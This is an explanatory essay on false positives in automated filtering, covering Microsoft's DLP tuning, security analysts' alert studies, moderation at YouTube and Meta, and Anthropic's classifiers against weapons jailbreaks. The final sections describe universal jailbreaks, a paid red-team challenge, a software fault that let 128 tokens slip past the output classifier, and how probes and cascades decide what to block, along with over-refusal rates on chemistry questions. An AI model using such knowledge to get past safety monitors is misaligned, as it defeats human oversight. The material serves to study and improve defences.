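- **Action:** After a match, the software can log the event, block the user but let her override the block by giving a reason, or block her outright.

A company could, for example, block card numbers in the emails of its call centre while only logging them everywhere else.

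In simulation, the software runs the policy on real activity and records what the policy would have flagged, much like a shadow deployment of an AI classifier. The administrator can read the matched items and adjust the conditions before the policy interrupts anyone's work. If a card policy already in force produces too many false positives, the administrator can copy it, change the copy and simulate the copy while the original keeps running. A simulation can last up to 15 days, according to Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode*. For email, chat and devices, it covers only new items.

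A fifteen-day simulation of a policy can miss problems in a business that runs on a monthly cycle. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* gives the example of a policy on financial data that produces a burst of alerts at the end of the month, when the accounting department emails its bills. An administrator who simulated this policy from the 3rd to the 18th would not see the burst.

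Microsoft recommends that, after simulation and tuning, administrators show notices to a small pilot group before enforcing the policy fully. Microsoft's newer *Understand DLP deployment and simulation mode* is more cautious about full enforcement, advising administrators to start only where they are confident in the policy and expand from there. People whose legitimate work gets blocked look for ways around the filter, and data sent by an unmonitored route is less safe than before. This advice comes from the seller, and Microsoft doesn't show how many customers follow it or what happens to those who don't.

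Overrides give administrators an easy way to learn about false positives. An employee whose email is blocked can type a reason and send the email at once, and the administrator gets a report of all the reasons. Library users in Greenville, by contrast, had to ask a librarian to unblock a site, and hardly any did. But the employee who decides that the block was a mistake also wants to send the email, and some overrides will come from people in a hurry who typed anything to dismiss the notice.

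### One tuning cycle

Microsoft gives the example of a company whose internal product numbers look like European tax identification numbers. Its policy on tax numbers flags messages about products, and staff report these as false positives. The administrator opens the report, notices how many there are, and examines the details until she sees the resemblance. She then uses a custom definition of a product number to exclude content containing one from the rule, reviews the policy, and submits the change.

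Excluding messages that contain a product number stops the false positives but creates a loophole. As Microsoft points out, a malicious employee who knows about the exclusion can add a product number to a message full of tax numbers, and the rule will ignore it. The loophole probably lets through honest mistakes as well, because invoices often list the products sold alongside the customer's tax number, and the rule will ignore those that do. The administrator would see only that alerts had fallen, as she intended.

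A better exclusion would ignore the product numbers but still count any tax numbers in the message. If the software can't do that, she could require a word such as "tax" near the number, though the rule might then miss a list of tax numbers without such a word nearby. Either way, the company has more to maintain, because it must update the definition of a product number whenever the catalogue changes.

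### Correct alarms with a legitimate explanation

The product numbers weren't tax numbers, so those alerts were wrong. The accounting department's bills do contain customers' financial information, and Microsoft advises accepting the alerts they set off. The administrator could raise the number of matches needed to set off the policy, but this would weaken it for the rest of the month. However, if she gets used to dismissing the month-end alerts, an employee could hide a leak among them.

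Investigating such alerts can also reveal a fault in the business. In Microsoft's example, a second policy, on personal data, flags the same bills, and the administrator finds that they contain more personal information than a bill needs. Microsoft suggests that, before changing the policy, the administrator ask accounting whether it needs that information. If accounting removed the unnecessary details, the alerts would stop and the customers' data would be safer.

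*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found that security analysts make the same distinction. The study surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's network for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of which sold their services to other organisations. The analysts mainly used intrusion detection systems and software that combines alerts from several sources, so the study is only indirect evidence about DLP.

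Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate for their own centre. One survey respondent estimated finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another estimated 50 in every 200.

When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, they found that many of these alerts were correct. Some interviewees used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it. They called an alert a "benign trigger" if the tool had detected what it was meant to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. A common example was an alert about an outdated version of Java that a company knew it was still using. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers, but they relied on what analysts told them and didn't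 count the alerts themselves.

The line between the two isn't always clear. One analyst had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The alarm had matched the intended words, as with a benign trigger, but no database command was involved. The centre couldn't switch the alarm off, because a real attack would contain the same words.

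Detecting card numbers more accurately may remove only some of the false alerts about leaks. Suppose that a card-number policy raises 100 alerts, of which 60 are for order numbers, 39 for legitimate bills and one for a leak. Its precision is 40% for card numbers but 1% for leaks. Exact matching against the customer database would remove the order numbers but still flag the 39 bills, because they contain customers' card numbers. To clear the bills, the software would need information about who is allowed to send what to whom.

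That knowledge is hard to keep up to date. One analyst's team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool, which colleagues had installed without telling them. Another team spent time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to a company the customer had just bought. Analysts who work for an outside firm know less about each business, and several said they felt pressure to report anything suspicious because they worried about looking incompetent or their employer being fined. Their customers have to sort through the extra alarms.

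Of the 21 interviewees, 14 worked in Britain and a partly overlapping group of 14 worked in the security industry. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts. An earlier interview study found that analysts didn't consider false positives much of a problem. The two results may be compatible if those analysts counted only false alarms, not benign triggers.

### How many companies block

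An analyst can dismiss a benign trigger, but a filter that automatically blocks it can stop the accounting department from sending its bills. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security operations centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because they don't trust the alarms enough. They cite the retailer Target, which had a $1.6 million malware detection system in 2013. The system could delete malicious files automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. When it detected the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data, a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

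It is harder to establish how many DLP programmes block data and how many only monitor it. Nobody without a DLP product to sell seems to have published good figures, either overall or by channel, such as email or cloud storage. The closest available source is Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 433 IT and security professionals sponsored by Jazz Security, a DLP vendor whose advertising calls rule-based DLP "broken". Among respondents whose organisations had lost data, 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 73% of the organisations had at least one confirmed incident in the previous two years.

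The 16% covers only each company's most significant incident, so it is not the share of companies that block. A company may block thousands of emails a year and still name one that got through as its most significant incident. People are also less likely to think of a blocked attempt as a data loss. The figure therefore probably understates how well DLP blocks, though it is consistent with the report's conclusion, quoted by IT Brew, that companies mostly use DLP to detect incidents and investigate them afterwards.

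The same respondents named generative AI tools as the most likely route for a leak, ahead of cloud uploads and company email. But only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their staff had sent to these tools. A company can't sensibly decide whether to block a channel if it doesn't know what data its staff send through it.

The *2025 DLP Disconnect Report* (2025) from Cyberhaven, another vendor, attributes weak enforcement to slow computers, constant false positives and annoyed users, which lead security teams to loosen their policies. Sixty percent of its respondents said that employees were always trying to get around the software. Cyberhaven sells a replacement for the older products it criticises, so its figures warrant some suspicion. But the explanation is plausible, because Microsoft also warns that early blocking drives users away, even though it has an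 interest in customers switching its policies on.

Microsoft sells software that gives each user a risk level based on how they handle data and applies the strictest policies only to high-risk users. Most people in an accounting department, for example, would avoid the strictest blocking. The software is less likely to stop the well-meaning chief executive in IT Brew's example, who emails a confidential file to a personal account without knowing the rules, because that executive may have had a clean record until then.

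## Automated moderation at YouTube and Meta

YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, screen material from billions of strangers and usually have only the video or post to go on, whereas an employer that filters its own outgoing email can ask the accounting department why it sent a bill. Both companies have long used classifiers to find content that breaks their rules, and human reviewers to check much of what the classifiers flag. In 2020 YouTube let its classifiers remove far more videos without human review. In 2025 Meta cut back its use of classifiers and stopped scanning for many of the less serious violations.

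### YouTube without its reviewers

Reviewers normally check most videos flagged by YouTube's classifiers before YouTube acts on them, and they often find that the flag was wrong. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

In March 2020, lockdowns kept YouTube's team of about 10,000 moderators from coming in to work, as Search Engine Journal reported. YouTube let its classifiers remove videos on their own, knowing that some of those videos would be harmless. Limiting the classifiers to what the remaining reviewers could check would have left more harmful videos up. YouTube warned users in advance to expect mistaken removals and slower appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a channel's closure, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke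 the rules.

YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals on those topics more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that children might copy. This fits the rule that a threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, though YouTube did not quantify either harm in its announcement.

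The removal counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement counts from The Verge Today. The last three rows are calculated by division.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
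| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The doubling of removals looks dramatic partly because removals were low in the first quarter of 2020. YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the year-over-year increase was about 27%.

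### Appeals as a measure of error

In the spring of 2020, YouTube reversed 49% of the removals that were appealed, or 1.4% of all removals. Neither figure is the false positive rate, though a critic could cite the first and the company the second.

The 49% covers only videos whose owners appealed. A teacher whose chemistry lesson was removed is more likely to appeal than a spammer who can upload the same video from another account, so 49% is probably too high for removals in general. The 1.4% is almost certainly too low, because it counts every unappealed removal as correct. Many owners had little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube had also withheld strikes, which took away one of the main reasons to contest a removal.

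If the true share of wrongful removals was between the two figures, YouTube wrongly removed between 160,000 and 5.6 million videos that quarter. To calculate a false positive rate, YouTube would also need the number of harmless videos that the classifiers left alone. If people uploaded 500 million harmless videos that quarter, for example, the rate would be between 0.03% and 1.1%.

The change from one quarter to the next is more informative. Owners appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals they won doubled. The most likely explanation is that removals had become less accurate, as YouTube had predicted. But YouTube had also added staff to handle appeals, and The Verge Today notes that some reinstatements may have come from appeals made in an earlier quarter. The counts can also be wrong. In 2024 YouTube revised its reinstatement figures for one quarter of 2023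 because of bugs in its reporting system.

Checking a random sample of removed videos, appealed or not, would have measured precision directly, but YouTube was short of reviewers.

The reviewers' absence also affected the classifiers. YouTube says it needs human review because reviewers' decisions train the classifiers and serve as a check on them. A reviewer who clears a flagged video gives YouTube a new labelled example of a false positive. When the classifier removes the video without review, YouTube gets that label only if the owner appeals, and the 3% of removals that owners appeal are hardly a representative sample. A few months of this may do little damage, but over a longer period YouTube would find it hard to notice drift in the classifiers.

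As reviewers returned, YouTube assigned them first to the areas where it thought they would have the most effect. The practice YouTube now describes in its help pages is close to the old one. The classifiers can act alone when they are highly confident, but in most cases they pass the video to a trained reviewer before YouTube takes action. A person also reviews each appeal.

### Meta narrows its scanning

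In December 2024, Meta still had its human reviewers and was removing millions of posts and other items a day. It estimated that one or two out of every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), excludes large spam attacks.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would loosen its restrictions on speech and end its fact-checking programme. He argued that the existing system made too many mistakes and had eroded users' trust, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). Meta would keep scanning for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. It still looked for bullying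 and some other harmful content to hide it from teenagers.

Meta also audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes so it could work on them, and gave others more information to judge by. It raised thresholds and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Because Meta narrowed its coverage and raised its thresholds at about the same time, its published figures can't show the separate effect of each change.

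According to Meta, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%, measured weekly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, average precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

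Meta's figures come much closer to a false positive rate than YouTube's appeals do. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. Users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that quarter, so if the total was at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed at most about 0.03% of it. Nearly everything people post is harmless, so this is also roughly the false positive rate. A system that wrongly removes only one post in several thousand can therefore still be wrong about one removal in ten. However, Meta makes these measurements itself and counts a removal as a mistake only if its own process labels it as one.

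### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that mistakes fell largely because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The removal figures give this some support. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Its actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period. If one in seven removals for hateful content was a mistake in both quarters, the number of mistakes would have fallen by 54% without any improvement in accuracy.

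Accuracy probably did improve somewhat. If 15% of removals were mistakes in December 2024 (the middle of Meta's range) and about 9% were in 2026, the share fell by roughly 40%. That alone can't explain the 75% fall in the United States, so either accuracy improved much more there than elsewhere, or much of the fall came from Meta removing less. The comparison is rough, because the early estimate excluded spam attacks and Meta may have counted the later figures differently.

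Appeals would have been a poor guide to mistaken removals here too. Appeals and restored posts both decreased in early 2025, but any large cut in removals would have reduced them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that Meta also restores some posts without an appeal, and others because circumstances have changed.

Whether Meta improved its classifier or switched it off makes no difference to the person whose post stays up. SMEX's objection is serious only if the narrower scanning also left more harmful content up.

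### How much harmful content people saw

Meta measures this by prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. To estimate it, reviewers label a sample of what users saw. In the first quarter after the change, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more and has fluctuated since.

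| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
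| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to the detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share appears to have tripled in a year and a half, but much of that increase may be an artefact, because partway through the series Meta retrained the reviewers who label the samples. It also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its 2026 figures. Still, Meta attributed at least part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, and it took extra measures in the second quarter to counter the rise. Meta credited the fall at the end of 2025 to changes in its detection technology, which is further evidence that detection matters.

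On a hypothetical service with 10 billion views a day, even a rise from 0.065% to 0.09% in violent content's share of views would mean 2.5 million more views of it every day.

Prevalence has two further weaknesses as a test of Meta's policy. Meta changed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time as its scanning, so content that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. Prevalence is also an average, so a surge of incitement in one small country during a riot or a war would barely change it.

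The second of these worried the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In April 2025 the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for sharing no public information about any prior human rights assessment. The Board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven consequences around the world, especially in countries with a recent crisis or armed conflict.

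Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before January and considered what would reduce them, including its other policies and user reports. It has also defended the general trade-off, arguing that overly broad enforcement subjects too many people to frustrating mistakes. In one such mistake, which the Board ruled on that April, Meta had taken down a drag artist's video over a supposed slur that the artist was using about themselves, as the rules allow. The Board noted that such mistakes can damage a person's livelihood as well as their freedom of expression.

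### User reports in place of scanning

Meta's answer depends on users reporting harmful posts and on somebody acting on the reports. Several cases cast doubt on both.

During the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, Facebook users reported three posts that supported the violence. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings. Meta's automated tools assessed the reports and left all three posts up, then confirmed those decisions when the users appealed. No person at Meta looked at any of the posts at that stage, according to the Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots*. Meta acknowledges in *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) that the post about mosques broke its rules. The Board later found that Meta should have removed all three.

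These posts came before the 2025 change, so they aren't evidence of its effects. They do show that a user report can just send a post to another classifier. If that classifier misses the same things as the one that scans new posts, the report adds only a delay.

In an older case described by the Oversight Board, a post went unreported on Facebook for nearly two years, until a user reported it three times in February 2023. Meta ranks reports by signals such as how widely a post is spreading and how severe the violation seems, and it automatically closes any that nobody reviews within 48 hours, as it did with these three. After the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the post did break its rules.

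After the change, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts that its researchers considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, or about 7.5% of the total, Fox Business reported. In 20 cases it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The 7.5% figure isn't a measure of recall, because the ADL chose the items itself and Meta's rules may have allowed some of them. There is also no matching test from before 2025. The 20 replies about capacity are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on how hate is defined.

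The European Commission has obliged Meta to simplify reporting for users in the EU, who could need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content, according to TV3's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. Meta must also let people explain their appeals and attach evidence. The Commission had found in October 2025 that Meta's appeal system didn't allow this, which is another reason appeals are an unreliable count of mistakes.

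User reports probably work best for content that bothers the people who see it, such as an insult in a comment thread. They work badly when viewers approve of the content, as in a group planning to join a riot. Child abuse material is the extreme case, and Meta never stopped scanning for it. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026).

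### Better classifiers and fewer reviewers

Meta has since begun to rely more on automation again, this time using large language models. In early 2025 it was already using them to take posts that were very unlikely to break the rules out of the review queue, which left reviewers more time for the rest. Meta also credits language models with a fall in nudity and sexual content on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the middle of 2026.

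In March 2026 Meta announced a wider move to such systems. It promised to let AI take the lead only where it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the hardest decisions. By November some employees were telling The Guardian that the change was going badly. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), they said Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size. They also said that the AI misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could reverse a decision.

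Meta answered that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and catch 10% more real violations. These figures come from internal tests that have not been independently checked, and Meta has not said publicly what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Even if the figures are right, the system could make more mistakes in total than the reviewers did if it made over about 15% more decisions, and the employees' complaint was partly about its speed.

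Little evidence comes from outside the companies. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. It can count only the cases it hears about and documents, and some may not have been mistakes or the work of AI. Across all the platforms it tracks, the group knew of 296 affected people who had appealed, and it could document a reply in 98 of those cases.

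## Anthropic's narrow filter for weapons questions

Meta's classifiers look for many kinds of violation, from nudity to terrorism. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers that blocked only one kind of content, help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Anthropic was concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, while the company considered adding some of the others, according to a footnote in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic believed that biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk", in a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. By September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described the filters as covering all four kinds.

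### Why the coverage was so narrow

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use such weapons. Anthropic hadn't established whether Opus 4 was that capable, but the model did better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic turned on the safeguards as a precaution, partly to practice using them before they were needed, and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be less dangerous.

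The experts Anthropic consulted thought building one of these weapons takes a long time and often fails. An amateur would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore didn't design the filter to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Its main worry was universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a universal one works on most questions in a subject, so an amateur could use it at every step.

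A calculation by Sharma and colleagues illustrates how an imperfect filter could still prevent most of the harm. They imagine a 50-step process in which a single failure ruins the project. An attacker completes each step 95% of the time with full answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. Without a filter, the chance of completing all 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If a filter halves the detail in 40% of the answers, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 2 in a million. Real attackers could repeat a failed step or ask again, so the true benefit would be smaller.

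Anthropic also argued against wider screening on the grounds that the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits. It also expected that few people would have a reason to look for a way around a filter that blocked few legitimate uses. Microsoft's warning that staff look for other routes when data loss prevention blocks their work supports this second argument. In return, Anthropic accepted weaker protection against threats that need only a little guidance and against routes to a weapon that it hadn't prioritised. It thought both were less likely but admitted that it was unsure.

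Organisations whose scientists need to ask blocked questions can apply for verified access, which exempts them from the classifiers. Anthropic limits this access to customers it already knows, keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on. An attacker might still steal an exempt customer's access key, so Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys.

A filter that blocks only a small share of all traffic can still block much of what a specialist asks. In tests before the launch, the classifiers blocked 100% of the material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. They also blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of test questions, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, although neither set contains the questions that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic counts these blocks as evidence of good coverage, but a virologist who asked similar questions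 at work would see most of them blocked and might well consider those blocks false positives.

### Training from a written constitution

Anthropic generates the examples it uses to train its classifier, whereas YouTube's classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions about real videos. Real requests for help with a biological weapon are probably too rare to train a classifier on. Anthropic starts from what it calls a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For Opus 4, the constitution divided uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but were related to weapons.

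Sharma and colleagues published example lists of forbidden and allowed topics for a chemical weapons classifier. The forbidden list includes acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on people who buy them. The allowed list is much longer. It covers the chemistry of fireworks, cooking and household cleaners, along with some entries that look out of place, such as creating a fake ID or a phishing scam. These are harmful, but this classifier should not flag them because they don't involve chemical weapons. Other entries, such as "purification of natural gas", reuse words from the forbidden list. Training on them makes the classifier less likely to treat the word "purification" as suspicious in itself, as a crude keyword filter would.

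A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for the categories on both lists. The researchers discard any refusals. They create more examples by paraphrasing the rest, translating them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than customers. They train another language model on this data to tell harmful content from harmless. They got the best results by starting from a model that had only been pretrained on text. A model with safety training may already treat every mention of explosives as harmful, regardless of the constitution.

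The examples from the allowed list improved the classifier's robustness against attacks by over 40%, even though they contain nothing to block. They help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

A constitution makes some of the upkeep easier. If the classifier keeps blocking questions about swimming-pool chemicals, for example, staff can add that topic to the allowed list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. In early experiments, this reduced false positives.

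Retraining against a new attack is also quick. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to test it, though deploying it could take days. In one trial, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the new classifier blocked more biology in general. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless examples of advanced biology could fix this. Without such fixes, an operator that patched one attack after another could unintentionally end up with a much wider filter.

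### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic to Claude.ai, its chat service. The researchers had made it as hard to break as possible to see whether outsiders could break it at all. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the system to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Upkeep therefore has to include testing that software as well as the classifier.

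Sharma and colleagues then expanded the allowed list, recalibrated the thresholds and trained on more data. A classifier covering the same four kinds of weapon as the prototype now refused about 1.74% of traffic. One for chemical weapons alone, built with the same methods, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers weren't testing the effect of coverage, and the two constitutions may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that dropping three kinds of weapon removed most of the remaining refusals.

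The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The filter reduced the success rate of a large set of test attacks from 86% to under 5%. The researchers also checked whether the output classifier stopped answers too late, and found that 117 of 10,000 attacks had already obtained harmful information when it cut the answer off.

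The extra refusals fell mostly on particular kinds of user. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, an exam covering school and university knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for people with advanced training. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks. The researchers concluded that the smaller ones didn't understand chemistry well enough to tell advanced work from dangerous work.

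A larger classifier needs more compute, though, and the small ones already added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The average input was 19,323 tokens, probably because it included earlier messages and documents, and the average answer was 607, so about 97% of what the classifiers read was input. The added cost would be a much smaller percentage on a service with short questions and long answers, because writing a token with the guarded model costs far more than reading one with a small classifier.

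### Judging the question and the answer together

Further testing revealed new kinds of attack, and in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues responded with the single classifier that judges the whole exchange. It scores the question first, then rescores the exchange every few tokens as the answer grows. They didn't have to train a new classifier because the existing input classifier worked well. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier and now had to read every answer too, which raised the compute for screening by 50%.

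### The cost of a cascade

Very few exchanges have anything to do with weapons, so a large classifier that reads all of them wastes most of its compute. The researchers therefore put a smaller classifier in front, to form a cascade. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the exchanges to the second, then

$$\text{average cost per exchange} = c_1 + e \times c_2$$

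The first classifier in this system cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. With $c_2$ set to 1, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, or 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first stage's 0.333 is 77% of that total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

They also switched to a newer second classifier, which by itself cut the compute needed to a third. Together with the cascade, that should have reduced screening compute by a factor of about 6.9 compared with the single exchange classifier. The reported factor is 5.4, so the round numbers for the first stage's compute and the escalation rate are probably a little too low.

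The first classifier can have many false positives because the second checks them before any user notices. But it must miss few attacks, since the second never sees the ones it misses. If the first caught 98% of attacks and the second caught 90% of those, the cascade would catch about 88%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

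Under the formula, halving the escalation rate would reduce the cost by only about 12%, from 0.433 to 0.383. A first stage that cost almost nothing would reduce it by 77%.

### Reading the model's own activations

A linear probe comes close to costing nothing, because the guarded model has already done most of the work. As a language model processes each token, it computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

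$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $k$ is a constant that the probe also learns. The sum inside the brackets is called the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a large positive logit means a probability close to 100%, and a large negative logit means one close to 0%. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and a constant of −4, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 4 = −2.5, and the probability of harm is about 8%.

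Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Reading every layer was worthwhile because probes that read fewer let more attacks through.

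But a plain probe makes too many mistakes, so the researchers changed its training in two ways. One was to average the logits over the last 16 tokens. The pharmacology student's harmless answer might name a poison, with a logit of 8 at that token and −4 at each of the other 15. Judged by that token alone, the answer has a harm probability of over 99.9%, and the system would stop it. The average logit is −3.25, a probability of about 4%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

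The other change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. If two exchanges opened with the same innocent question about pesticides and only one later turned to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weighted the loss most heavily at the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then score the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful, but it gets a heavy penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. This suits a filter that works while the model is writing, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer. In tests on recorded attacks, the averaging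 and the weighted loss each helped, and together they helped most.

With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the finished probe caught more attacks than the smaller of the two cascade classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for its extra flags on harmless scientific requests. This omission matters because scientists are most likely to notice those flags.

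### Mixing the two scores

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The second stage then combines both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \times z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \times z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe still counts toward the decision because it and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the tests, an equal mix of the two worked nearly as well as the best mix. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair using the same attacks they used to measure its success, which probably inflates the results slightly.

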